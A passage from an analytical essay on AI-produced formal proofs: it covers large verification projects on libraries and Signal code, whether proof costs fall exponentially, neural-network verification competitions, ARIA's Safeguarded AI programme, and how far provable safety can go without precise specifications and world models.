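3. State the theorem: for every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check.
4. Have Claude write a proof in Rocq, and have the core of Rocq check it.

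A 64 MB input is about 512 million bits, so the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits. The proof covers all of them, whereas fuzzing can try only a negligible share.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the guarantee's limits. The proofs cover 239 entry points, so other parts of the same libraries may still crash. They apply to programs that do one thing at a time with a fixed amount of memory, and they rely on a mathematical description of RISC-V and Linux. A program can also return the wrong answer without crashing. Anthropic published specifications for other programs that Claude could not prove, so the 123 libraries are the successes from a longer list.

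*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026) describes proofs on a scale that was still new. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) adds that a program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in libexpat, an XML-reading library, that let certain inputs overrun the memory set aside for them. Some of the theorems therefore describe the repaired code rather than the code people were running.

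Two smaller parts of the project dealt with more than crashes. Claude proved that the zlib code in the Linux kernel follows the published standard for the format. It also wrote a program that runs a subset of Python, and proved that the program matches a formal description of how Python behaves. To compare it with ordinary Python, the team ran more than 1.7 million random programs through both. The results agreed 99.95 per cent of the time, and the disagreements, up to about 850, were all known edge cases.

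Most people run these libraries on other processors, mainly x86 or ARM. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, explains why x86 is harder to verify. The routine that compares two pieces of text has 14 instructions in the RISC-V version, but 316 in the version that the standard Linux library uses on the team's x86 processor. The team started in mid-September 2026 and by 30 October had a proof covering one x86 program from start to finish. The proof applies to only one type of processor, and it doesn't rule out a crash during startup, before the program reaches its main part.

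In November, Google DeepMind proved stronger properties of code that runs on phones. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) shows that the encryption code behind the messaging app Signal has several of its intended security properties. One is *forward secrecy*, which means that someone who steals today's keys can't read yesterday's messages. Another is that a conversation becomes secure again after a break-in. The theorems cover the ARM instructions the processor carries out, so a mistake by the compiler can't undermine them. But they apply only to a small test program for one-to-one conversations, not to the whole of Signal's library (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026).

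In the Signal project, people guided the AI agent that wrote the specifications, and other agents then worked on the proofs by themselves. The proofs came to about 6.5 million lines and depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor. People have to get those 26,000 lines right, but the checker can verify the rest, which is more than 99 per cent of the total.

### Is the trend exponential?

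The main results so far look like this:

| Date | What the proof covers | Recorded effort | Lines of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Robbins conjecture | 5 weeks on a 50-MIPS computer | – |
| 2005 | Four-colour theorem | – | 60,000 |
| 2009 | seL4 does what its specification says | 20 person-years | 200,000 |
| July 2025 | One rule in the design of a blockchain | 4 person-weeks | – |
| October 2026 | 239 test programs do not crash | "A few weeks" | 180 million |
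| November 2026 | Security of a Signal test program | – | 6.5 million |
| Late 2026 | Fermat's Last Theorem | 11 days, 6 billion tokens of AI output | 13 million |

category.xyz's *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* gives the effort of proving the blockchain rule that every accepted transaction must be able to pay its fees. It notes that AI agents were much less effective at the time.

An exponential is easy to draw through this table. If all 15 people named on Anthropic's announcement worked full time for four weeks, they spent 60 person-weeks on 123 libraries, or about half a person-week each. Verifying seL4 took about 1,040 person-weeks. The labor per program would then have fallen about 2,000-fold in 17 years, which is 11 halvings, or one every 18 months, much like Moore's law.

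I wouldn't trust that figure. Any two points fit an exponential, and these two measure different things. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does exactly what it should for every input, whereas most of the October proofs show only that a program doesn't crash. The decline also doesn't look steady. In mid-2025, experts were still doing much of the work themselves. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an expert in formal methods was surprised by how many complex proof steps Anthropic's new coding agent could complete, but still had to act as its "project manager". Most of the fall in cost therefore seems to have come within about a year and a half, after a long period of little change.

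Counting lines is no better as a measure. At seL4's rate of 10,000 lines of proof per person per year, 180 million lines would take 18,000 person-years, but people writing those proofs by hand would have made them shorter. Reported line counts can also differ for the same project. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) gives over three million lines for the Signal proofs, about half the figure in the technical report.

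Success rates are easier to compare from year to year, but they soon approach 100 per cent. On miniF2F, a set of competition-style problems, the best early models proved fewer than 30 per cent of the statements in 2021, and the best system proved almost all of them in 2025. Bursuc and colleagues found that success at completing proofs in Dafny rose from 68 to 96 per cent in about a year. The failure rate halved three times, from 32 to 4 per cent, but two measurements can't show whether that pace will last, and neither can a test that models almost always pass.

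A proper series would track the cost of the same task over time. Each year, researchers could re-prove seL4 from scratch with the best model available, using the same specification, and record the money and expert hours spent. They would have to keep the published proof out of the models' training data, which would be hard. Five or six years of this data would be enough to estimate a rate. The current evidence supports a weaker claim, that the cost of proof-writing labour has fallen a great deal and very recently.

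### Response, Shortage and Supply for software

Response holds, because people verified far more software within weeks when more proof-writing labour became available. But the totals don't show how cost grows with program size. If each part of a program needs its own proof and the parts interact little, cost should grow roughly in proportion to size. It could grow much faster if the parts interact a lot, and verifying a whole operating system might remain too expensive long after libraries become cheap to verify. Running the same method on programs of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 instructions would start to show how cost scales.

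A shortage of labour also held back formal verification of software, at least where people can state what they want the software to do. The best evidence is seL4, because it passes McCarthy's test of whether a method works when run slowly. Formal verification already worked in 2009 for anyone who could put 20 person-years into it, so the method wasn't missing an idea. Automating the labour did require new ideas, including language models and ways to coordinate many agents, but these came largely from people working on AI in general. Verification researchers benefited from them much as neural-network researchers benefited from GPUs developed for video games.

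For Supply, the price of AI work matters more than the price of chips. The Fermat proof took six billion tokens of output, which would cost $150,000 at an assumed price of $25 per million tokens for a leading model. If prices kept falling five- to tenfold a year, the rate Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues measured, the same output would cost between $150 and $1,200 in three years. That trend also has a short history, so the forecast could easily be wrong by a few years. But even a much slower fall would leave proof cheaper than it was in 2009.

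Small groups can already afford some formalisation work. In a side experiment, Anthropic's researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions to formalise Vinogradov's three-primes theorem in three days. The theorem says that every large enough odd number is the sum of three primes.

If Supply keeps holding, the labour of writing proofs will stop being the bottleneck. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that verifies software, think this has already happened for much of their work, and that the bottleneck is now writing the specification, modelling the system and choosing which assumptions to make.

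## Provable safety: what cheaper proofs leave unsolved

McCarthy's test of whether a method lacked only speed was to run it slowly and see if it worked. Proofs now take so little labour to write that provable safety needs a more extreme version, which is to ask what safety theorems people could give a perfect prover that immediately settled any precise mathematical statement. If they can already state the theorem they want, they lack only the proof, but otherwise easier proving won't help until somebody finds a way to state it.

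### What people could ask a free prover

Many properties of software are easy to state exactly. A program is *memory-safe* if, for every input, it reads and writes only the memory set aside for it. Information flow also has a short definition. Let out(p, s) be everything an outsider can observe when a program runs on public input p and secret s. The program leaks nothing about the secret if

out(p, s) = out(p, t) for every p, s and t

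The definition rules out only leaks through the things it lists as observable by an outsider. If the list leaves out running time, a program can satisfy the definition and still reveal a password by taking longer over some guesses than others. Limits on permissions are simpler. The theorem might be that the program carrying out an AI system's requests opens only files on a fixed list, whatever the AI requests. Nobody has to understand the AI to state or prove this, because the theorem is about the program around it.

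Theorems about robots, cars and power grids also need a world model. A car travelling at v metres per second, whose brakes slow it by b metres per second every second, stops within v²/(2b) metres. At 20 metres per second on a dry road, where b is 6, it needs about 33 metres, and a prover that cost nothing to run could confirm that the car's software always brakes in time. On ice, b might be 1.5 and the car would need about 133 metres, so it could crash even though the proof, which assumed b was 6, was still valid.

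Proofs about such systems often use a *barrier function*, which assigns a number to every state of the system. If the number starts below some limit, never rises from one step to the next and is above the limit in every dangerous state, the system can never reach a dangerous state. Finding a suitable function can be very hard, but checking one is usually much easier, so finding one is a good job for AI. The guarantee still depends on how accurately the equations describe each step.

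Existing test problems show how approximate those equations can be. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes one about keeping a small drone stable. Its designers replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small neural network trained to imitate them, which is easier for verification tools to handle, so a proof covers the imitation rather than the original equations. Another problem is about a network that plans the flow of electricity through a power grid. The problem's designers acknowledge that the changes in demand they allow do not exactly match physical laws.

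Even if proofs took no effort, we could not yet prove that an AI adviser does no serious harm, because nobody can state that claim as a theorem. The theorem would need a definition of serious harm, a model of what people do with advice, and some account of what would have happened without the advice. The same accurate answer about pesticides might help one person save a crop and another poison a neighbour.

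People can state narrower properties to prove instead. One of the competition's problems is about filters that recognise when someone is asking a chatbot whether it is human, or asking for medical advice. A language model turns each sentence into a point in a 30-dimensional space. The designers rephrase a question in many ways, draw the smallest box around the resulting points, and ask for a proof that the filter recognises every point in the box. But a new rephrasing may fall outside the box, and recognising a medical question doesn't ensure that the chatbot answers it safely.

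### Objections and replies

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the world. Dickson's example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to rule out certain failures in the lander's software, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. By the figures Dickson cites, Mars missions have failed about half the time, and software accounts for about 20 per cent of the risk. Perfect software would therefore lower the failure rate only from about 50 per cent to about 40 per cent.

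One reply is to check the world model while the system runs. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's May 2026 plan for a British research programme, describes systems that combine a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller. The monitor compares sensor readings with the world model's predictions. If the model predicted that braking would slow a car by 6 metres per second every second, but the sensors measured 1.5, the car could switch to a backup controller that drives much more slowly. This works only if the system detects the ice before the car needs to stop.

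Living things, including people, are much harder to model than brakes. Tegmark and Omohundro hoped for proofs that machines that make DNA could not produce anything harmful. Dickson replies that predicting what a new virus does to a person would require simulating a human body, with its 36 trillion cells, for years. The most advanced simulation he cites, from 2022, covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. The simulation would also need accurate starting data. In 2024 Google scientists finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain. The map took 1,400 terabytes, so a whole brain would take about 1.4 billion. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says such a proof would need "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

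A commenter on Dickson's essay objects that supporters of provable safety had proposed something narrower, such as a DNA machine that provably cannot make certain known pathogens. That theorem needs no simulated body. It could say, for example, that the machine never makes a sequence containing any 50-letter stretch on a fixed list, which is an ordinary statement about software. A prover that cost nothing to run could settle it, and the result would be useful. But this weaker property is possible to state because it leaves out some of the danger. The list can't include a virus that nobody has thought of, and a customer might order harmless-looking pieces and join them together.

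Dickson also doubts that anyone could define misinformation precisely, because a genuine photograph can mislead when shown out of context. Proving a narrower theorem helps less here, since no list of forbidden sentences would cover such cases.

Another reply is to prove a limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out. Ammann's plan includes specifications that limit how likely a harmful outcome is compared with doing nothing. Dickson counters that such figures are estimates, and that a machine with a 1 per cent chance of making a dangerous pathogen is much less attractive than one that can't. The arithmetic partly supports him. If a proof shows that the probability of harm is at most p when the world model is right, and the model has a probability q of being wrong, then

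probability of harm ≤ p + q

If p is one in a million and q is 1 per cent, the limit is just over 1 per cent. Better proofs can reduce p, but reducing q requires better knowledge of the world.

The designer can also make the world model less specific, so that it is less likely to be wrong. For example, the theorem can allow the brakes to slow the car by anything from 1.5 to 9 metres per second every second, instead of assuming exactly 6. Proofs that take less effort make it easier to cover the wider range. But the car then has to keep 133 metres from any obstacle when travelling at 20 metres per second, even on a dry road, which makes it less useful.

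Even a correct proof about a machine's design may not apply to the machine actually in use. Dickson points out that a buyer can't easily check that every wire and transistor matches the design in the proof. Someone using a chatbot over the internet can't tell whether the company is running the system it verified. He concludes that proofs would need continuous physical inspections, which AI companies are unlikely to accept. Ammann lists checking that a machine matches its proof as an open problem, and suggests adapting cryptographic methods that let a company demonstrate a fact without revealing its secrets. Such methods could help show which program a computer is running, but would be less useful for finding physical defects such as a faulty valve.

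Supporters also propose restricting AI to narrow tasks, each with its own world model. An AI that only balances a power grid is easier to specify than one that answers any question. Hatfield-Dodds objects that such restrictions are uncompetitive, because other developers will offer general systems. Later events support his objection, and Ammann writes that timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only under such restrictions has become less likely.

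Finally, AI might do the modelling as well as the proving. Dickson accepted in 2024 that AI would probably help with proofs, but he expected modelling to remain the main difficulty. Experts had already spent millions of hours on it, and he saw no reason to think that expert-level AI systems would change this quickly. The speed of the Fermat project weakens his argument, but Lean could check every step of that work on a computer, whereas a model of a virus has to agree with experiments on living things. Those experiments take time however many AI systems are used.

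### Bounding what a neural network can do

Neural networks may also control cars, drones and power grids. Verification tools calculate limits on a network's output over a whole range of inputs.

Take a network with one input x, between −1 and 1, and two rectified linear units, which turn negative numbers into 0. The first receives x and the second −x, so the sum of their outputs, y, is the absolute value of x. Suppose the theorem is that y never exceeds 1.5. A tool can try three methods:

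1. *Intervals.* Each unit's output is between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2. This is too loose to prove the theorem, because it ignores the fact that the two units are never on together.
2. *Straight lines.* In this range, the outputs of the two units are never more than (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2. Adding these cancels x and shows that y is at most 1, which proves the theorem.
3. *Splitting.* If the lines are also too loose, the tool treats "unit on" and "unit off" as separate cases. When x is positive, the second unit is off and y equals x, which is at most 1. The case where x is negative works the same way.

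The best tools combine straight-line bounds with splitting and run on GPUs. Splitting takes the most computation because each extra unit can double the number of cases. A small network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions has 300 units, so splitting could in theory produce 2^300 cases, a number with 91 digits. In practice, the bounds settle most cases before the tool has to split them further.

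These methods work well on the competition's problems. The winner in 2026 settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the stated property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Eleven teams entered, up from eight in the previous year's contest, which Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The networks varied widely in size:

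| Network | Adjustable numbers | Inputs that vary | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision adviser | 13,000 | 5 | Advice meets set rules |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Label stays the same if every pixel changes by up to 1/255 of its range |
| Power-grid planner | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | Violations of the grid's limits stay within a tolerance |
| Generator of driving images | 500,000–68 million | 5 | The car in the picture is at about the requested distance |
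| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 1 to about 150,000 | Label stays the same if chosen pixels change |

VGG-16, the largest of these networks, entered the competition in 2022. A language model with a trillion parameters is about 7,000 times as large as VGG-16 and 13 million times as large as the bigger of the two vision transformers. The transformers' designers kept them shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify. The properties being proved are also modest. A proof that tiny changes to one photograph don't alter its label doesn't show that a car will recognise the next pedestrian.

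One set of results shows what more compute could and couldn't achieve. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, took six image classifiers trained to resist small changes to their pictures, and gave the winning tool up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 problems. It ran out of time on 5 per cent. The classifier with the highest proven accuracy labelled 83.5 per cent of its test pictures correctly. The tool proved that the label was stable for 66.0 per cent of the pictures and ran out of time on 6.6 per cent, so unlimited time could raise the proven figure to at most 72.6 per cent. For most of the other correctly labelled pictures, some tiny change does fool the network, so only a better network would help.

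Larger networks also make the proofs harder. When Kaulen widened this classifier, the share of problems on which the tool ran out of time rose from 6.6 to 14.3 per cent. If splitting one more unit doubles the work, a thousandfold increase in compute allows only about ten more splits. Much of the progress has come from ideas that avoid splitting, such as better lines. AI may also speed up that work. Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe used Anthropic's coding agent to write a new tool in two months, and it came second, settling 3,108 problems. The tool mostly combined known techniques, so it is better evidence that AI can do expert work than that it can come up with the missing ideas.

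The tools' answers are also less trustworthy than proofs in Lean. The fourth-place tool gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues hope the competition will eventually require tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

### Shorter proofs from understanding a network

Another approach is to work out how a network works and use the explanation to shorten the proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on 151 tiny one-layer transformers in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Each transformer read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and had to output the largest. There are 64^4, or about 17 million, possible sequences, few enough to test them all.

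The researchers found that the transformers pay much more attention to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. They used this explanation to write 102 kinds of proof, each giving a minimum accuracy over all possible sequences. Three of them show the trade-off:

| Method | Operations needed | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Try every sequence | 2^47, or about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Separate the network's parts and check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2^25, or about 34 million | 95.3% |
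| Use the whole explanation | 2^21, or about 2 million | 70.2% |

The middle method uses the fact that if this kind of transformer gets certain simpler sequences right, it must also get the more varied ones right. This cuts the computation needed for the proof by a factor of about four million and lowers the guarantee by less than five points. Cutting the computation by another factor of 16 lowers the guarantee by 25 points, because the explanation leaves out small parts of the network and the proof must allow for the most damage those parts could do.

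More compute can't make up for a missing explanation as inputs get longer. Going from four numbers in a sequence to ten would multiply the work of trying every sequence by more than 69 billion, but the work for the middle method by only about six. A language model processes thousands of words at a time, so trying every input is infeasible no matter how much compute is available.

Unexplained parts are a serious obstacle in bigger networks. Suppose a network has 10,000 small unexplained effects, each of which can shift the output by 0.01 in either direction. If they are random and independent, they mostly cancel and shift the output by about 1. Without information about how they combine, a proof has to allow for a shift of 100. Gross and colleagues had this problem with only a few parts, and suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel. They suggest settling for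 arguments about what typically happens, which would be weaker than a proof.

Later researchers extended the method to other small networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) found that a better explanation gave shorter proofs and tighter guarantees for networks that learn to combine symmetries, such as rotations of a solid. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gave a formal proof of how a layer that earlier researchers had left unexplained does clock arithmetic. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the main bottleneck for larger models is that people have had to write these proofs by hand. If so, making proofs easier to write should help a great deal. But a person or an AI would still have to find the explanation, and if Gross and colleagues are right, part of a large network may have no short one.

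### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest public test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that the UK's government-funded Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) started in 2024 under David Dalrymple. The original plan was close to the framework that he and his colleagues published that year. Teams would build tools for writing world models and specifications, an £18 million project would develop AI that could use them, and a "gatekeeper" would let AI control systems such as power grids only with a mathematical guarantee. *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, 2025) reports that ARIA chose nine teams to work on applications.

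In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the £18 million AI project and moved the money to the tools. Dalrymple wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that recent models had all been more capable than he expected, and that many of the abilities he had planned to pay for would now arrive without his funding. The move was sensible because a small funder adds little to progress that is already happening, which is also why it shouldn't try to make chips cheaper by buying them.

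ARIA then dropped its planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists eight new projects that share £22 million. Their targets range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026), Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as director, writes that teams choose new goals every eight weeks and that independent attackers test what they build.

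The programme had thus moved from theorems that need a world model to theorems about software, which people can already state. ARIA attributes the change to faster AI progress than expected, the growing urgency of cyberattacks, and the quicker results possible in software, rather than to the difficulty of world models. Ammann concedes that getting specifications and assumptions right for a real system "remains genuinely hard".

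The results so far are mostly groundwork. ARIA has funded more than 20 theory projects on the mathematics of world models and specifications. A team working on medicine supply chains interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of how the chains operate and was still working with companies to build and test a system in late 2026. The cybersecurity projects were too new to judge, and the programme runs until the end of 2027. (All the sums above are budgets, not money already spent.)

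### Whether specifications and world models are inputs too

Provable safety would look much more promising if specifications and world models also got better as AI improved. They would then be improving inputs rather than ideas that someone still has to come up with, and people could forecast when they would be good enough.

ARIA is betting partly on AI to help write specifications. A funding notice, Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, allots £14.2 million to tools that include AI assistants for writing and reviewing world models and specifications. Ammann's May 2026 plan lists this as an aim but gives no measurements of progress. In the Signal project, an AI agent wrote specifications under human guidance, so AI can reduce the labour. That doesn't show that the specifications capture people's wishes better than earlier ones did. The translation test that Tolmach and Klaus cite measured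 one system at one time, so it can't show a trend.

Making proofs easier to produce can indirectly improve specifications. If someone left out half of the absolute-value specification, a prover could quickly show that a useless function passes, and the author would see that something was missing. AI could also generate thousands of bad programs and check whether any of them pass. This finds gaps only if somebody can recognise a bad program, which is easy when the program does arithmetic but hard when it gives advice.

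Some world models, including those used to forecast weather and predict protein structure, have clearly improved with better inputs. In both cases people could compare predictions with what happened. But these successes are mostly reductions in average error, while a safety proof needs a limit on the worst error, which may occur in a situation missing from the data.

Testing whether AI is getting better at writing safety specifications would take fairly few resources. Researchers could choose a type of machine with a long record of accidents, hide the accident reports, and ask each new generation of AI to write a specification from the design documents. For each specification, they would count the accidents it would have ruled out and measure how much harmless behaviour it would have forbidden. Steady improvement over several generations would suggest that specifications for that kind of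 machine are an improving input to provable safety.

### The five conditions for each kind of theorem

| Condition | Software properties | Physical limits | An adviser does no serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response | Holds | Holds for small systems | Fails for now |
| Shortage | Mostly holds | In doubt | Fails |
| Supply | Likely | Likely for proof, unclear for world models | Likely for proof, which is not what is missing |
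| Advantage | Probable | Unclear | Fails for now |
| Aim | Holds for security, partly for AI safety | Holds where the world model is accurate | Would hold if anyone could state the theorem |

For software, the favourable reading is strong. The recent verification projects support Response, Shortage and Supply, and proof also has an advantage over fixing bugs one at a time. Ammann argues that a proof removes a whole class of bugs, whereas better bug-finding helps attackers about as much as defenders, who then need time to install each fix. Between 2012 and 2017, a programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, built verified flight software, including some for a crewed helicopter, and expert attackers could not break it.

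Dependence on cheaper proofs is a real sign of promise here because of the gains already made, though there are good reasons to expect limits. The cost of proof may rise much faster than program size, and specifications may become the shortage once people want more than "does not crash". Automatic patching is improving too. Anjana Rajan, in *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts*, adds that every component may behave exactly as proven while the whole system remains unpredictable. Secure software can also run an AI that gives terrible advice.

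Supporters of proving that machines stay within physical limits can cite neural networks with up to 680,000 parameters that plan power flows, barrier functions that AI can search for and a small program can check, and monitors that detect errors in the world model. Engineers understand power grids and brakes well, and staying within physical limits is the property they want. Sceptics can reply that a lack of proofs is only one of several obstacles. Verification tools still struggle with large networks, and world models leave things out. Simulation and testing also become cheaper as AI improves, so proof may gain no more than they do. The supporters' case is more convincing for a machine with well-understood physics in a controlled place, such as a substation, than for a robot in a home with children.

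The case for waiting is weak if the goal is an adviser that does no serious harm. Easier proofs do not imply that future AI will help people define harm, or that enough narrow theorems will cover most of what people want, though either might happen. Rival methods, such as training a model to behave well and monitoring what it does, can use better AI now without a complete definition of harm. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes AI that writes verified software, but says it does not replace work on AI safety itself.

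Success with software could even make this problem worse if people start to mistake the theorems they can prove for the safety they wanted. Drug researchers made a similar mistake when they got much better at finding molecules that stick to a protein and took that for success at finding effective drugs. A company could truthfully advertise an adviser program as "formally verified" because it never crashes and never opens a forbidden file, even though the proof doesn't show whether its advice is worth following.
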